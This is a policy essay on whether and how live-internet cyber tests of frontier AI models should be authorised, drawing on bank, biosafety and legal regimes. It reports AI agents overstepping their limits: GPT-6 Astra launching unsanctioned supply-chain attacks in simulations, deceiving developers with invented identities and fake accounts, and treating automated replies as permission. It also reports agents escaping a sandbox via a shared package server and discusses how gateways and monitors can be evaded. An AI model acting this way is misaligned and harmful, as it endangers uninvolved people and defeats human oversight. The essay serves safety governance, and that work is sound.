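*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes the experiment, which AISI ran before Astra's public release and with its cyber classifiers switched off. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software the target uses, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project. AISI gave the models a cyber evaluation to complete and used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario. When the agent ran a command or wrote to a developer, another model made up the response. *GPT-6 Astra ran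 supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) notes that no real systems were touched.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The percentages include only completed attacks, so the share of runs with some out-of-scope action may be higher.

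AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often requested permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The older models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, never requested permission, so a supervised gateway that waits for such a request would have been useless with them. With Astra, the gateway would have needed a person who could refuse.

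The study is good evidence that testers can measure some dangerous conduct without exposing anyone to it. It is a much better guide to what a model will attempt than to what would succeed. The real maintainer refused in July, but in the study the simulator determines whether the malicious code runs and whether the developer falls for the false identity.

AISI's live runs in July provide limited evidence of how well the simulated rates match live ones. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in 35 of those runs and completed no supply-chain attack. If its true rate were the simulated 6.3%, it would complete none in 35 runs about 10% of the time, so the result is compatible with that rate but also with a much lower one. The live and simulated scenarios also differed. Rebuilding the July test in Petri, with Mythos 5, would be a more useful check of whether the simulation produces roughly what happened.

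### If the model suspects a simulation

AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model may behave differently if it notices signs that its surroundings are simulated, and a world generated by language models is likely to contain such signs, for example a server that gives inconsistent answers.

The error could go in either direction. A model that suspects a test might behave well to get a good result, which would make the simulated rate too low. Or it might decide that nobody can get hurt and attack more freely, which would make the rate too high. Both are plausible for Astra.

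A real connection doesn't remove the problem, though people who favour live tests can argue that it does, because the test depends on what the model believes about the connection. In Irregular's environments, models attacked real systems while believing that they were in a simulation. AISI couldn't establish when its July agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and called the evidence so far mixed. A live test, which has real victims, can be just as hard to interpret as a simulated one.

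Testers can at least check how much the attack rate changes when they run the same scenario at several levels of realism. They could also compare runs in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without writing it down. The objection is much weaker if the rate hardly changes, but if it changes a lot, testers shouldn't quote a single number.

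A low failure rate deserves more suspicion than a high one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider that result alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. But if the model carries out a simulated attack, this shows that it will attack under some conditions.

AISI itself raises a harder objection. Its method drew on earlier incidents, so it is good at finding similar ones, but AISI calls the detection of new kinds of failure an urgent open question. The live internet is full of things that no one building a simulation would think to include, which is probably the best argument for using it. That argument is hard to act on, because testers looking for unexpected failures can't say beforehand who might get hurt.

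### A test of necessity

A usable rule is to let testers request live internet access only when they can name a question that no safer method can answer. "Realism" is too vague to count as a question. The request should state the question, the decision that depends on it, and the offline result that left it open. It should also explain what each safer substitute would get wrong.

The offline test has to come first. If the model succeeds, it has already shown the capability, so the request for live internet access is refused. If the model fails, the testers should read the transcripts to see where it got stuck. They should supply any tool it couldn't find. If it had everything it needed and still made no progress, the failure is no reason to open a connection.

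A test on the live internet should be able to change a decision. OpenAI already treats GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber, so a live test to confirm that it is dangerous would put strangers at risk for very little benefit.

The table applies the rule to some illustrative questions.

| Question | Safest method that could answer it | Live access? |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model take over a hardened company network? | Offline range | No |
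| Would it do better with the tools attackers download? | Local copies | No |
| Can it exploit a flaw published this week? | Recorded web that staff refresh before the run | No |
| Will it deceive outsiders to finish a task? | Simulated internet, at several levels of realism | No |
| Can it evade a professional security team? | Volunteers defending an offline range | No |
| Would a cloud provider's fraud checks stop it from opening accounts under false names? | The provider's real checks, if the provider can't copy them | Yes, to that provider only and with its consent |

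AISI's July test would not have met this rule, because local copies could have supplied the tools. Irregular's insider scenario would not have met it either, because its target was fictional.

Testing a model against the cloud provider's real fraud checks justifies a live connection, but only to that one service, because the checks change constantly and may be impossible to reproduce elsewhere. It is difficult to think of a question that needs the whole internet and that testers could ethically investigate. Testing whether a model could find and break into an organisation that nobody selected in advance probably does need the whole internet, and no substitute would answer the question fully. But testers cannot get consent from a victim the model has yet to choose, so they should leave the question unanswered.

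## How are other dangerous tests authorised?

Regulators already oversee tests and experiments that could harm people not involved in them. Financial authorities supervise simulated attacks on working banks, British regulators decide who may work with genetically modified organisms, and the US government controls which laboratories may hold the most dangerous pathogens. These schemes differ in what requires approval and who bears the risk.

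### Attacks on working banks

In a threat-led penetration test, a financial firm pays professionals to attack its live systems, using the methods of criminals or hostile states that might target it. The UK's scheme, CBEST, dates from 2014. According to the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a regulator can request a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, or a firm can ask for one itself.

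The EU has a similar framework, TIBER-EU, which national authorities may adopt voluntarily. The EU also has binding rules in Articles 26 and 27 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). Firms that authorities select must test their live production systems at least every three years, according to the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure, which closely follows TIBER-EU.

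Because the tests are risky, the Commission restricts them to firms for which they are justified. Systemically important banks must run them, as must payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, unless the authority decides that a firm's importance or risk doesn't warrant a test. For the most significant banks, the authority is the European Central Bank (ECB), as Regulation Tomorrow explains.

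The firm then sets up a control team, a small group that manages the test and keeps it secret from the staff defending the systems. CBEST calls for the team to include senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so that it finds out quickly if the defenders detect the attack and can prevent a false emergency. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) has the team plan for this in advance, so that nobody reports the test to the police as a real attack.

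The next step is to set the scope. Under the EU rules, the firm has six months from the authority's notice to submit a document listing its critical functions, the systems behind them and the attackers' objectives. It must give reasons for any critical function it leaves out. The firm's management body approves the document first, then the authority does. In CBEST, the regulator names the important services, the firm proposes the systems, and they agree on what the attackers should try to compromise.

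The firm also has to show that its attackers are competent. An outside team in the EU needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, five references, and insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. A firm can depart from these requirements in exceptional circumstances if it reduces the resulting risks and records how. Firms may use their own staff, but must bring in outside testers for every third test.

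CBEST relies more on accreditation. The Bank of England accredits the companies, which must also belong to the industry body CREST and employ people who have passed its examinations. A firm that suspects its testers of manipulating the results is supposed to tell CREST, and testers who suspect the firm of leaving weak systems out of scope, or of warning its defenders, are supposed to tell the regulator.

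CBEST testers need permission covering the systems in scope before they attack anything, because without it they could be breaking the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's law against hacking.

The schemes differ most over who approves the attack plan. In the EU, both the control team and the authority must approve it. The plan lists permitted and forbidden techniques, including ethical limits on deceiving staff, and describes each expected route of attack. The control team's leader and the authority's test managers must agree to any later changes to the targets or scope. In CBEST, the regulator comments on a draft at a workshop, but the firm accepts the final plan and only has to inform the regulator. The EU procedure is therefore closer to special authorisation.

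The attack itself lasts at least 12 weeks in the EU, with progress reports at least weekly. The control team can halt it without outside permission if a system might be damaged. In exceptional circumstances, the EU rules let the test continue as a joint exercise with the defenders, but only if the authority agrees beforehand. It is sensible for any dangerous test to require approval for continuing in such circumstances but not for stopping.

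Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", such as a login that takes them past the obstacle. CBEST also lets them stop once they are able to do real damage, without doing it. Both ideas would suit AI evaluations. An evaluator could give a model the access it failed to gain instead of opening another connection, and could count a run as successful once the model was able to cause the harm.

Afterwards, the testers remove their backdoors and securely delete any passwords they obtained. Under the EU rules, they have four weeks to report, and within ten weeks of the attack they replay it with the defenders. The firm then analyses the cause of each weakness and writes a plan to fix it. In CBEST, supervisors follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer.

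The EU authority also issues an attestation that records the dates, the functions tested, the length of the attack, whether the firm used internal testers and which documents the authority examined. According to the ECB, the attestation confirms that the test followed the rules, which allows authorities in other countries to rely on it. The test has no pass or fail result, and the attestation doesn't certify that the bank is secure. An AI containment audit could produce a similar document, but bystanders would still want to know whether the barriers held.

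### What the bank tests find, and who consents

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Many of the weaknesses testers found were basic, such as unpatched systems, passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, and poor separation between development and production networks. Some firms' monitoring missed attackers who disguised their activity as legitimate traffic.

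These regulated firms are some of the best-resourced in the country, so outside attackers clearly find weaknesses that normal supervision misses. That supports adversarial testing of AI sandboxes. It is much weaker evidence that live tests are safe, because the Bank counts the attackers' successes but not how many tests disrupted a service or harmed a customer.

The Bank also strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and regulators will ask firms that don't to explain why. A new team brings different methods. An AI developer that always used the same containment auditor would miss out on this variety, particularly if the auditor always attacked with the same model and scaffolding.

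The most important difference from AI tests is consent. A bank owns most of the systems under attack, can restore them from backups and bears much of the loss if something breaks. Its suppliers can join the control team when the test involves their systems. Its customers don't consent individually, but the bank has to assess the risk to third parties, and its regulator has a duty to consider them. The software maintainer whom an agent pressured during UK AISI's July test had no such relationship with the testers or anyone supervising them.

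Bank tests also use attackers of known competence to measure the defences, whereas AI evaluations measure the attacker. An authority can learn a lot about a human tester, who has a career to lose, from references, insurance and professional codes. In an AI test, these give it some information about the company running the test but don't help it predict what the model will do.

The timetable would also need to change. CBEST projects take nine to 12 months on average, far longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Weekly progress meetings are reasonable when testers spend three months trying to move through a bank's systems undetected. But UK AISI's July incident was over within three days, so a weekly meeting could have come too late to stop any of it.

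### Genetically modified organisms

In Britain, anyone working with genetically modified organisms in a laboratory or factory must follow the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014. "Contained use" is work in which barriers limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. The university or company doing the work assesses the risk, with advice from a safety committee, and assigns work with micro-organisms to one of four classes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, handles notifications of such work and decides on them jointly with environment ministers.

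| Class | Risk | What must happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | The organisation notifies HSE when it first uses the premises and waits for an acknowledgement. Later class 1 projects there need no notification. |
| 2 | Low | It notifies HSE of the work. If the premises are new to class 2, it waits up to 45 days; otherwise it can start once HSE acknowledges the notification. |
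| 3 | Moderate | It needs written consent. A decision takes up to 45 days for premises already approved for that class, and up to 90 days for others. |
| 4 | High | The requirements are the same as for class 3, with stricter containment. |

A laboratory new to class 2 must notify the regulator and can start work after 45 days if the regulator has not objected. A class 3 project needs prior written consent, so it cannot start until the regulator has made a decision. An overloaded regulator therefore delays dangerous work but lets low-risk work go ahead by default.

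To get consent, the applicant describes the organisms, the purpose of the work, the containment measures and the treatment of waste. If a containment failure could seriously endanger people outside, there must also be an emergency plan. The regulator can ask for more information or attach conditions, and can later change or withdraw the consent. HSE inspects the premises. After an accident, the organisation must immediately report what happened, what escaped and how much, and what it has done in response.

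Two features would carry over well to AI tests. First, the class depends on the containment the work needs, so modifying an organism can move it into a different class. An AI test would similarly be classified by its combination of model, missing safeguards and connections. Second, if an applicant is unsure between two classes, the stricter measures apply unless the regulator accepts evidence for the weaker ones. Before July, UK AISI effectively did the reverse by continuing to rely on a judgement about earlier, weaker models.

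Treating premises and projects separately is also worth copying. A regulator could examine a cyber range thoroughly once, then decide more quickly on each test there. Without that earlier examination, a 90-day decision on a test of GPT-6 Astra could have come after the model's successor went on sale.

Pathogens can escape even from approved laboratory sites. In Britain's best-known case, foot-and-mouth virus got out of a high-containment site at Pirbright in Surrey in 2007 and infected animals at eight farm premises. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from faulty drains carrying laboratory waste. The research institute and vaccine manufacturer that shared the site had disagreed about who was responsible for maintaining the drains. The government department that licensed the work was also a major customer of the institute.

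The outbreak predates the 2014 regulations, and the site worked under a separate licence for animal pathogens, so it doesn't show how well the current scheme works. But OpenAI's agents also got out through a shared service, the package server. An authorisation that covers each laboratory or test separately can easily miss the equipment they share.

Biological risk classes fit AI models less well in other ways. Biologists can usually start from decades of experience with the parent organism, and its ability to cause disease rarely changes much within a few months. But evaluators often learn what a new model can do only by running the dangerous test. Laboratory drains and air filters also have to cope only with accidents, whereas a model may search its sandbox for configuration files that show how the sandbox is set up.

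### Dangerous pathogens in the United States

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. With limited exceptions, a laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any of these pathogens or toxins.

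The application lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The laboratory appoints a "responsible official" with the authority to make sure people follow the rules, and prepares plans for security, biosafety and emergencies. The FBI checks whether each person is legally disqualified, for example by certain criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are suitable and keep assessing them after they start. A registration lasts up to three years, and the laboratory needs an approved amendment before it adds an agent or a new kind of work.

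A registered laboratory still needs separate approval for some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. Special authorisation for AI tests would be similar, in that an approved organisation would still need permission before running a particular dangerous evaluation.

Inspectors visit before registration and can return without notice. A laboratory must report any theft, loss or release immediately and send a full written report within seven days. The programme can suspend or revoke the registration, and violations can lead to fines or prosecution.

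The reporting rule produces information that AI testing lacks. Henkel, Miller and Weyant at the CDC counted 727 reports to the agency between 2004 and 2010, of which 639 concerned possible releases and 88 concerned losses. Eleven people caught infections in the laboratory, and none died. A "release" can be a spill or a needle injury inside the building, so most of these events were far less serious than they sound. Small failures are worth counting because they are common enough to reveal patterns before a big one happens. An AI equivalent would include blocked escape attempts and failed pre-flight checks as well as attacks on outsiders.

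Registration and inspections didn't prevent one of the programme's worst failures. In 2015, a private laboratory found live anthrax spores in material that was supposed to contain only dead ones. The material came from Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah that had been sending out such samples for about a decade. Its samples had reached nearly 200 laboratories, directly or through other recipients. Dugway had used radiation to kill the spores and then tested only a small part of each batch for survivors. Containment auditors have the same statistical problem with clean runs, because a limited number of tests can miss a rare failure.

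In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office also found that the programme's inspectors were not structurally independent of every laboratory they inspected. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture ran the programme, which also regulated their own laboratories. The same conflict of interest could arise if UK AISI both ran cyber tests and approved them.

Vetting people would only partly carry over. Background checks make an employee less likely to steal a model's weights or a working exploit, but none of the 2026 incidents needed a malicious employee. Possession is also harder to control. A laboratory can lock its vials in a freezer and count them, but anyone can copy a model whose weights are public and test it without telling a regulator. Registration would work best for the few organisations with access to unreleased models or to versions without safeguards.

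The law requires the government to review the list of agents at least every two years, which is also too slow for AI. Between reviews, AI models could go from failing every run on a hardened network to completing all of them, with no change in the rules. The requirement for approval would have to depend on a measured ability or a missing safeguard, because a list of named models would soon be out of date.

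### The live internet has no close equivalent

The financial authorities base approval on the importance of the firm, the British biological rules on the risk of the work, and the American programme on possession of a listed agent. The British approach seems the best starting point for AI cyber tests, because most evaluations run on offline ranges and don't need a regulator's written decision. The bank tests have better procedures for controlling an attack under way, and the American programme has more useful rules on reporting small failures.

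None of these authorisation schemes fits a test on the open internet. In a bank test, the attackers target live systems, but the owner is known and has agreed. Laboratory work may put strangers at risk, but it uses barriers meant to keep the organism away from them.

British law treats the deliberate release of a genetically modified organism, such as a field trial of a crop, separately from contained use. The applicant needs consent from the environment minister or the devolved equivalent, who decides after taking expert advice and letting the public comment. A live AI test is more like a release than laboratory work, since the testers open the barrier on purpose. But the applicant for a field trial can say where the field is, so the neighbours can find out and object. UK AISI could not have given the same notice in July, because the agents did not find the people they contacted until the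 runs were under way.

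## What would authorisation of a live test involve?

Developers and testers currently approve live tests themselves. OpenAI has described its approval process in more detail than most, but that process mainly governs releases.

### Who approves tests now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management makes the final decision. The company's Safety and Security Committee, now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can also delay a model's release until the committee's concerns are addressed, as The Decoder reported when OpenAI set up the committee.

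OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for a Critical model. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It said the advisory group "may" review these judgements and the board committee may oversee them. An outside test with the classifiers off doesn't move a model to a new stage, so a review tied to stages could miss it.

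The size of the harms a committee considers also matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as a severe harm. UK AISI's July incident fell far below that threshold, so a committee that considered only severe harm could have approved the July test without overlooking anything in its remit.

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI listed what it would review in tests by outsiders. The list included requests for internet access and lowered safeguards; how the parties agree on scope, isolate the test, handle credentials and monitor the test; what should make them stop; and whom they tell after an incident. An authorisation form could follow this list closely, but also require the consent of anyone whose systems the model might reach and state who decides, both of which the list omits.

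In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which goes a little further on the decision to proceed. It mainly addresses organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It calls for a structured risk assessment before an evaluation starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The Vanguard USA reports that organisations should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments* is primarily for the senior leaders who authorise cyber tests of AI models, such as chief information security officers.

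Sign-off by a senior leader is useful because it makes one person answerable, but leaders can approve a test too easily. UK AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and a leader who relied on that judgement in July would have signed off. The leader may also be responsible for the release date that the test is delaying.

### How testing stopped and restarted

The pauses after the July incidents also involved authorisation decisions, because somebody had to decide to stop testing and later to allow it again.

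On 28 July, after stopping its runs, UK AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI then set three conditions for resuming the highest-risk cyber tests: tighter internet controls, real-time monitoring and a review of test design. About nine weeks after the incident, AISI reported that it had met all three and had also worked on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations.

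The conditions were public and specific, which is more than most organisations offered. The NCSC supported the work, but AISI chose the conditions, carried out the changes and announced that it had met them. Someone outside the institute could have checked at least one of these claims, for example by trying to reach the internet from a range.

Anthropic also stopped its cyber evaluations in July, and it will not restore live internet access to internal agent tests until it is confident that it can control the agents. Outsiders could not tell when Anthropic had met that condition. A usable condition would include a specific test, such as ten surprise drills in which staff detect and stop a forbidden connection.

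UK AISI's testing also depended on a decision in Washington. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in September the Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities had judged them secure. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again get models before release. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* adds that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Access to models was therefore already a form of permission to test, but it did not depend on whether AISI's test environments were safe.

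### Whose permission the law requires

None of these approvals can make it lawful to attack somebody else's computer. In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to use a computer with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from someone who is. Section 3 applies a similar rule to acts that impair a computer, whether the person intends the damage or is reckless about it.

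An attack on an online shop would be unauthorised until the shop agreed to it, even if UK AISI's director, Anthropic's board and an experienced auditor had all approved it.

The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that users' permission for a company to enter their Facebook accounts was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. A tester who wants a model to enter a customer's cloud account should therefore get permission from both the customer and the cloud provider.

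Both laws are much better suited to an attack that a person orders than to one that an agent starts on its own. The British offences require the person to know that the access or act is unauthorised. UK AISI's staff did not tell an agent to deceive a software maintainer, and they appear not to have expected it. A tester who opened the same connection today would know that this could happen, but English criminal courts generally infer intention from foresight only when the defendant saw the result as virtually certain. An agent misbehaved in about one in 12 of AISI's July runs, which is far below that standard.

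If that reading is right, the criminal law clearly forbids a planned attack on a stranger but may not cover a tester who runs a serious risk of one. Civil claims might fill part of the gap. The American act lets some victims sue, for example when their losses reach $5,000 within a year, but they too would face the question of intent. An authorisation procedure would be useful mainly because it deals with the risk before anyone has to argue about the tester's intent.

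Testers might hope to rely on the US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research. Since May 2022, the department has told federal prosecutors to decline cases against people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith. To qualify, researchers must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use what they learn primarily to make that class of system, or its users, safer.

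A live capability test fits this badly because its purpose is to learn about the model, and the outside computer is only a means of doing so. The policy also doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent civil claims. A company that invites researchers to look for flaws in its products offers firmer protection, because the invitation is a form of consent. But such invitations have terms, which often rule out deceiving staff, and the tester would need a model that reliably followed them.

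Governments have some powers to enter computers without the owner's consent. In the UK, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 provides warrants for this to the intelligence services, defence intelligence and law enforcement, but not to UK AISI. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. CAISI is part of a standards agency, so the exemption wouldn't cover its tests. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, but an exemption for authorised intelligence work is a poor basis for testing a commercial model on a stranger's website.

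Reform seems unlikely to change this soon. British security researchers have campaigned for years for a statutory defence, but Parliament had not added one to the Computer Misuse Act by the end of 2025. That December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. That defence would not obviously cover someone who runs a model without restrictions to see what it does.

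In October 2026, Narayan announced amendments to different legislation, the planned Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and proper reviews of serious AI incidents. The amendments would help people learn from a test that went wrong, but wouldn't require anyone to get permission before running one.

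### An application for a live test

A procedure for authorising live tests could combine the existing guidance with what the law requires of the tester. The procedure, applicant, model and figures below are all illustrative.

A testing company wants to run an unreleased model at OpenAI's Critical level, with its cyber classifier off, to find out whether a large cloud provider's fraud checks would stop the model from opening accounts under false names. The model would work inside an otherwise offline range and reach the provider through a gateway that holds every request until a person approves it. The company asks for 20 attempts over two weeks.

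First, the company places the test in a risk tier. The tier depends on the model, the safeguards and the connection together.

| Tier | Tests | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Offline, with safeguards on or a model below High | A recorded decision by the tester's own staff |
| Middle | Offline, with the classifier off and a model at High or Critical; or connected, with safeguards on and a model below High | A valid containment audit, and sign-off by a senior leader outside the test team |
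| Top | Every other connected test | The full procedure, with an independent written decision |

This test belongs in the top tier. The levels are OpenAI's, so other developers would have to agree on equivalents. When a model's level is not yet known, which is often why testers run an evaluation, the stricter tier should apply. Under that rule, Astra would have counted as Critical in August, before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

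The developer then has to show that no safer method could answer the question. It meets this requirement because the provider's checks change constantly and the developer can't copy them. The reviewers also ask what decision depends on the answer. The developer says it will block automated account creation before release if the model opens accounts in three or more attempts. If the model opens none in 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, so the developer has to say whether it would release the model without the block on that evidence. If it would add the block anyway, there is no reason to run the test.

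The company has also asked for general web access so that the model can read how fraudsters get past such checks. The reviewers strike this out because saved copies of the relevant pages would be enough.

### Scope and consent

The rules of engagement permit the model to use the provider's public sign-up pages and the interface customers use to create accounts. It may open one account per attempt. It must not use a real person's identity, contact anyone who has not agreed to take part, or do anything with an account once it is open. When the account opens, the attempt counts as a success and the gateway closes.

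Someone has to check that these rules match the access the model gets. OpenAI reports that in July, UK AISI authorised the agents to attack the simulated networks but not to interact with systems outside them. Nobody could have enforced that boundary as OpenAI describes it, because AISI also wanted the agents to download tools, which means interacting with outside systems. In the invented test, the gateway allows connections only to the listed addresses, so even a model that ignores its instructions can't reach any others.

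The rules also make human review feasible. If each attempt takes about 40 requests, 20 attempts produce 800, and a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each can check them all in under seven hours.

The next step is to get the owners' consent. The cloud provider agrees in writing, through an executive with authority over the sign-up system. Its consent covers the use of false names as well as access, because fraud laws may also apply. A few of its managers know the dates and can halt the test, but its fraud investigators don't know about it, because a warning would spoil the result.

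The reviewers then find that when someone signs up, the provider sends a photograph of their identity document to a separate company, which decides whether it is real. The model would be trying to deceive that company's system with a forgery, but nobody has asked for the company's consent, and the provider can't give it on the company's behalf. The reviewers therefore refuse the application, however good the gateway may be.

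The provider also sends each new customer a code by text message, through a telephone network. The testers own the numbers that receive the codes, and the network only carries the messages, as it would for any customer, so its operator doesn't have to consent. Requiring consent from everyone who carries a packet of data would make live tests impossible. It is reasonable to require it only from those whose systems or staff the model will attack or try to deceive.

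The testing company could leave out the document check, but the test would then measure weaker fraud checks than a real criminal faces. Instead, it asks the identity company for permission. The identity company agrees on condition that it receives any successful forgeries, and the testers apply again.

### From the audit to the decision

The range has a containment audit from six weeks earlier, but the auditor attacked it with an older model. The settings checks can still be used if nothing has changed. The attacks have to be repeated on a copy of the range with the model the company now wants to test.

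The auditor must also examine the gateway, which wasn't part of the original offline range. An agent might hide information in a field of the sign-up form, so the auditor tries to pass a message through an approved request. The auditor also disconnects the reviewer's screen during an attempt to confirm that the gateway then refuses everything.

An independent decision-maker now receives the application, the consents, the audit and a short paper by someone assigned to argue against the test. Neither the testing company nor the developer has a vote. The decision-maker must give written reasons, and silence never counts as approval. In this case, the decision-maker approves five attempts, and the other 15 can go ahead only if the first five stay within the rules. This condition is easy to impose and limits the damage if everyone has misjudged the model.

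The decision-maker could refuse approval even if every document were in order, for example if the auditor's agents had got a message through the gateway and nobody had yet explained how.

### Running and ending the test

Two people supervise each attempt. One reviews the requests, and the other watches the range and can stop the run. The provider can also stop it by telephone. Nobody needs permission to stop the run, but the decision-maker must agree before it restarts.

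Automatic monitoring alone would be too slow for this job. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI designed its system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. That could be enough for an agent still looking for a way out of a sandbox, but an agent that already has a working connection could deceive several people in that time. Holding each request avoids the delay, provided that a person actually reviews it. In UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes took an automated reply as permission, so the gateway must refuse requests when the reviewer is away.

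The supervisors also need a list of events that end the test at once. The list would include unauthorised communication with outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions, which the American guidance gives as examples of control incidents, according to National Law Review. It would also include any request that suggests the model is trying to influence the reviewer.

Before the test, the company tells the national cyber security agency the dates and network addresses it will use, so that the agency can quickly identify the activity if somebody reports it as a real attack. If the model reaches anyone outside the agreed scope, the testers must tell that person or organisation, the developer and the agency within 24 hours.

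That would be much faster than what happened in 2026. UK AISI detected its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. In another case, OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. A deadline that starts at detection would not shorten the months in which some incidents went unnoticed.

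The authorisation covers one version of the model in one configuration. It expires after 20 attempts or two weeks, whichever comes first. It also lapses if the developer raises its estimate of what the model can do, if the provider or the identity company withdraws consent, or if a similar test goes wrong elsewhere.

Under the last condition, an approval given in June for UK AISI's July test would have lapsed when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and somebody would have had to decide again whether to allow the test.

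Within a month, the company reports to the decision-maker the number of accounts opened, every request the reviewer refused, every time somebody stopped a run, and any near misses. The American guidance defines near misses as events that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming an incident. The provider and the identity company learn how the model got past their checks before anybody else does, and the public version leaves those details out. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. This is sensible because lawyers tend to slow this down after an incident.

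### Who should decide

A developer's board would be the quickest choice to authorise a live test. It can get all the information about the model and order staff to stop. Boards and managers sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. For example, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training in 2026, although those decisions followed serious incidents.

The company benefits from a live test, but people outside it bear much of the risk. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging an internal culture "that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A court has yet to rule on that allegation. But even a careful board would be judging its own company's test, so its approval should be required but not sufficient.

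A government institute such as UK AISI understands these tests better than almost anyone and has no product to release. But it also runs them, so it would sometimes decide on its own applications, and always on a kind of work it wants to continue. It would also be in a weak position to refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. A company that disliked a refusal could take its next model to another evaluator.

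A regulator could have powers that AISI lacks, including the powers to inspect and punish, and could develop consistent rules over many cases. But lawmakers would have to create those powers and fund staff to evaluate applications, and governments have recently preferred voluntary arrangements. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities. A regulator with few specialists would probably either approve whatever the developer recommended or refuse anything unfamiliar.

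The remaining option is a joint panel, which might include a member from the national cyber security agency, a technical evaluator with no contract with the applicant, and someone appointed to represent people outside the test. The last member matters most, because the others work in a field that regarded open internet access as normal until July. The weakness of a panel is that it spreads responsibility, so each member may assume that another has checked the gateway. Giving every member a veto and publishing which members approved each test would reduce this risk.

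For now, a small panel looks like the best choice for the top tier, with the developer's approval required first. The panel could start without new legislation because an outside tester usually can't switch off a model's classifiers without the developer's help. A developer could promise to give that help for live tests only after the panel had agreed. This wouldn't work for a model such as Kimi K3, whose public weights anyone can run. It would also depend on the developer keeping its promise even when a release was late.

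### Forty-eight hours

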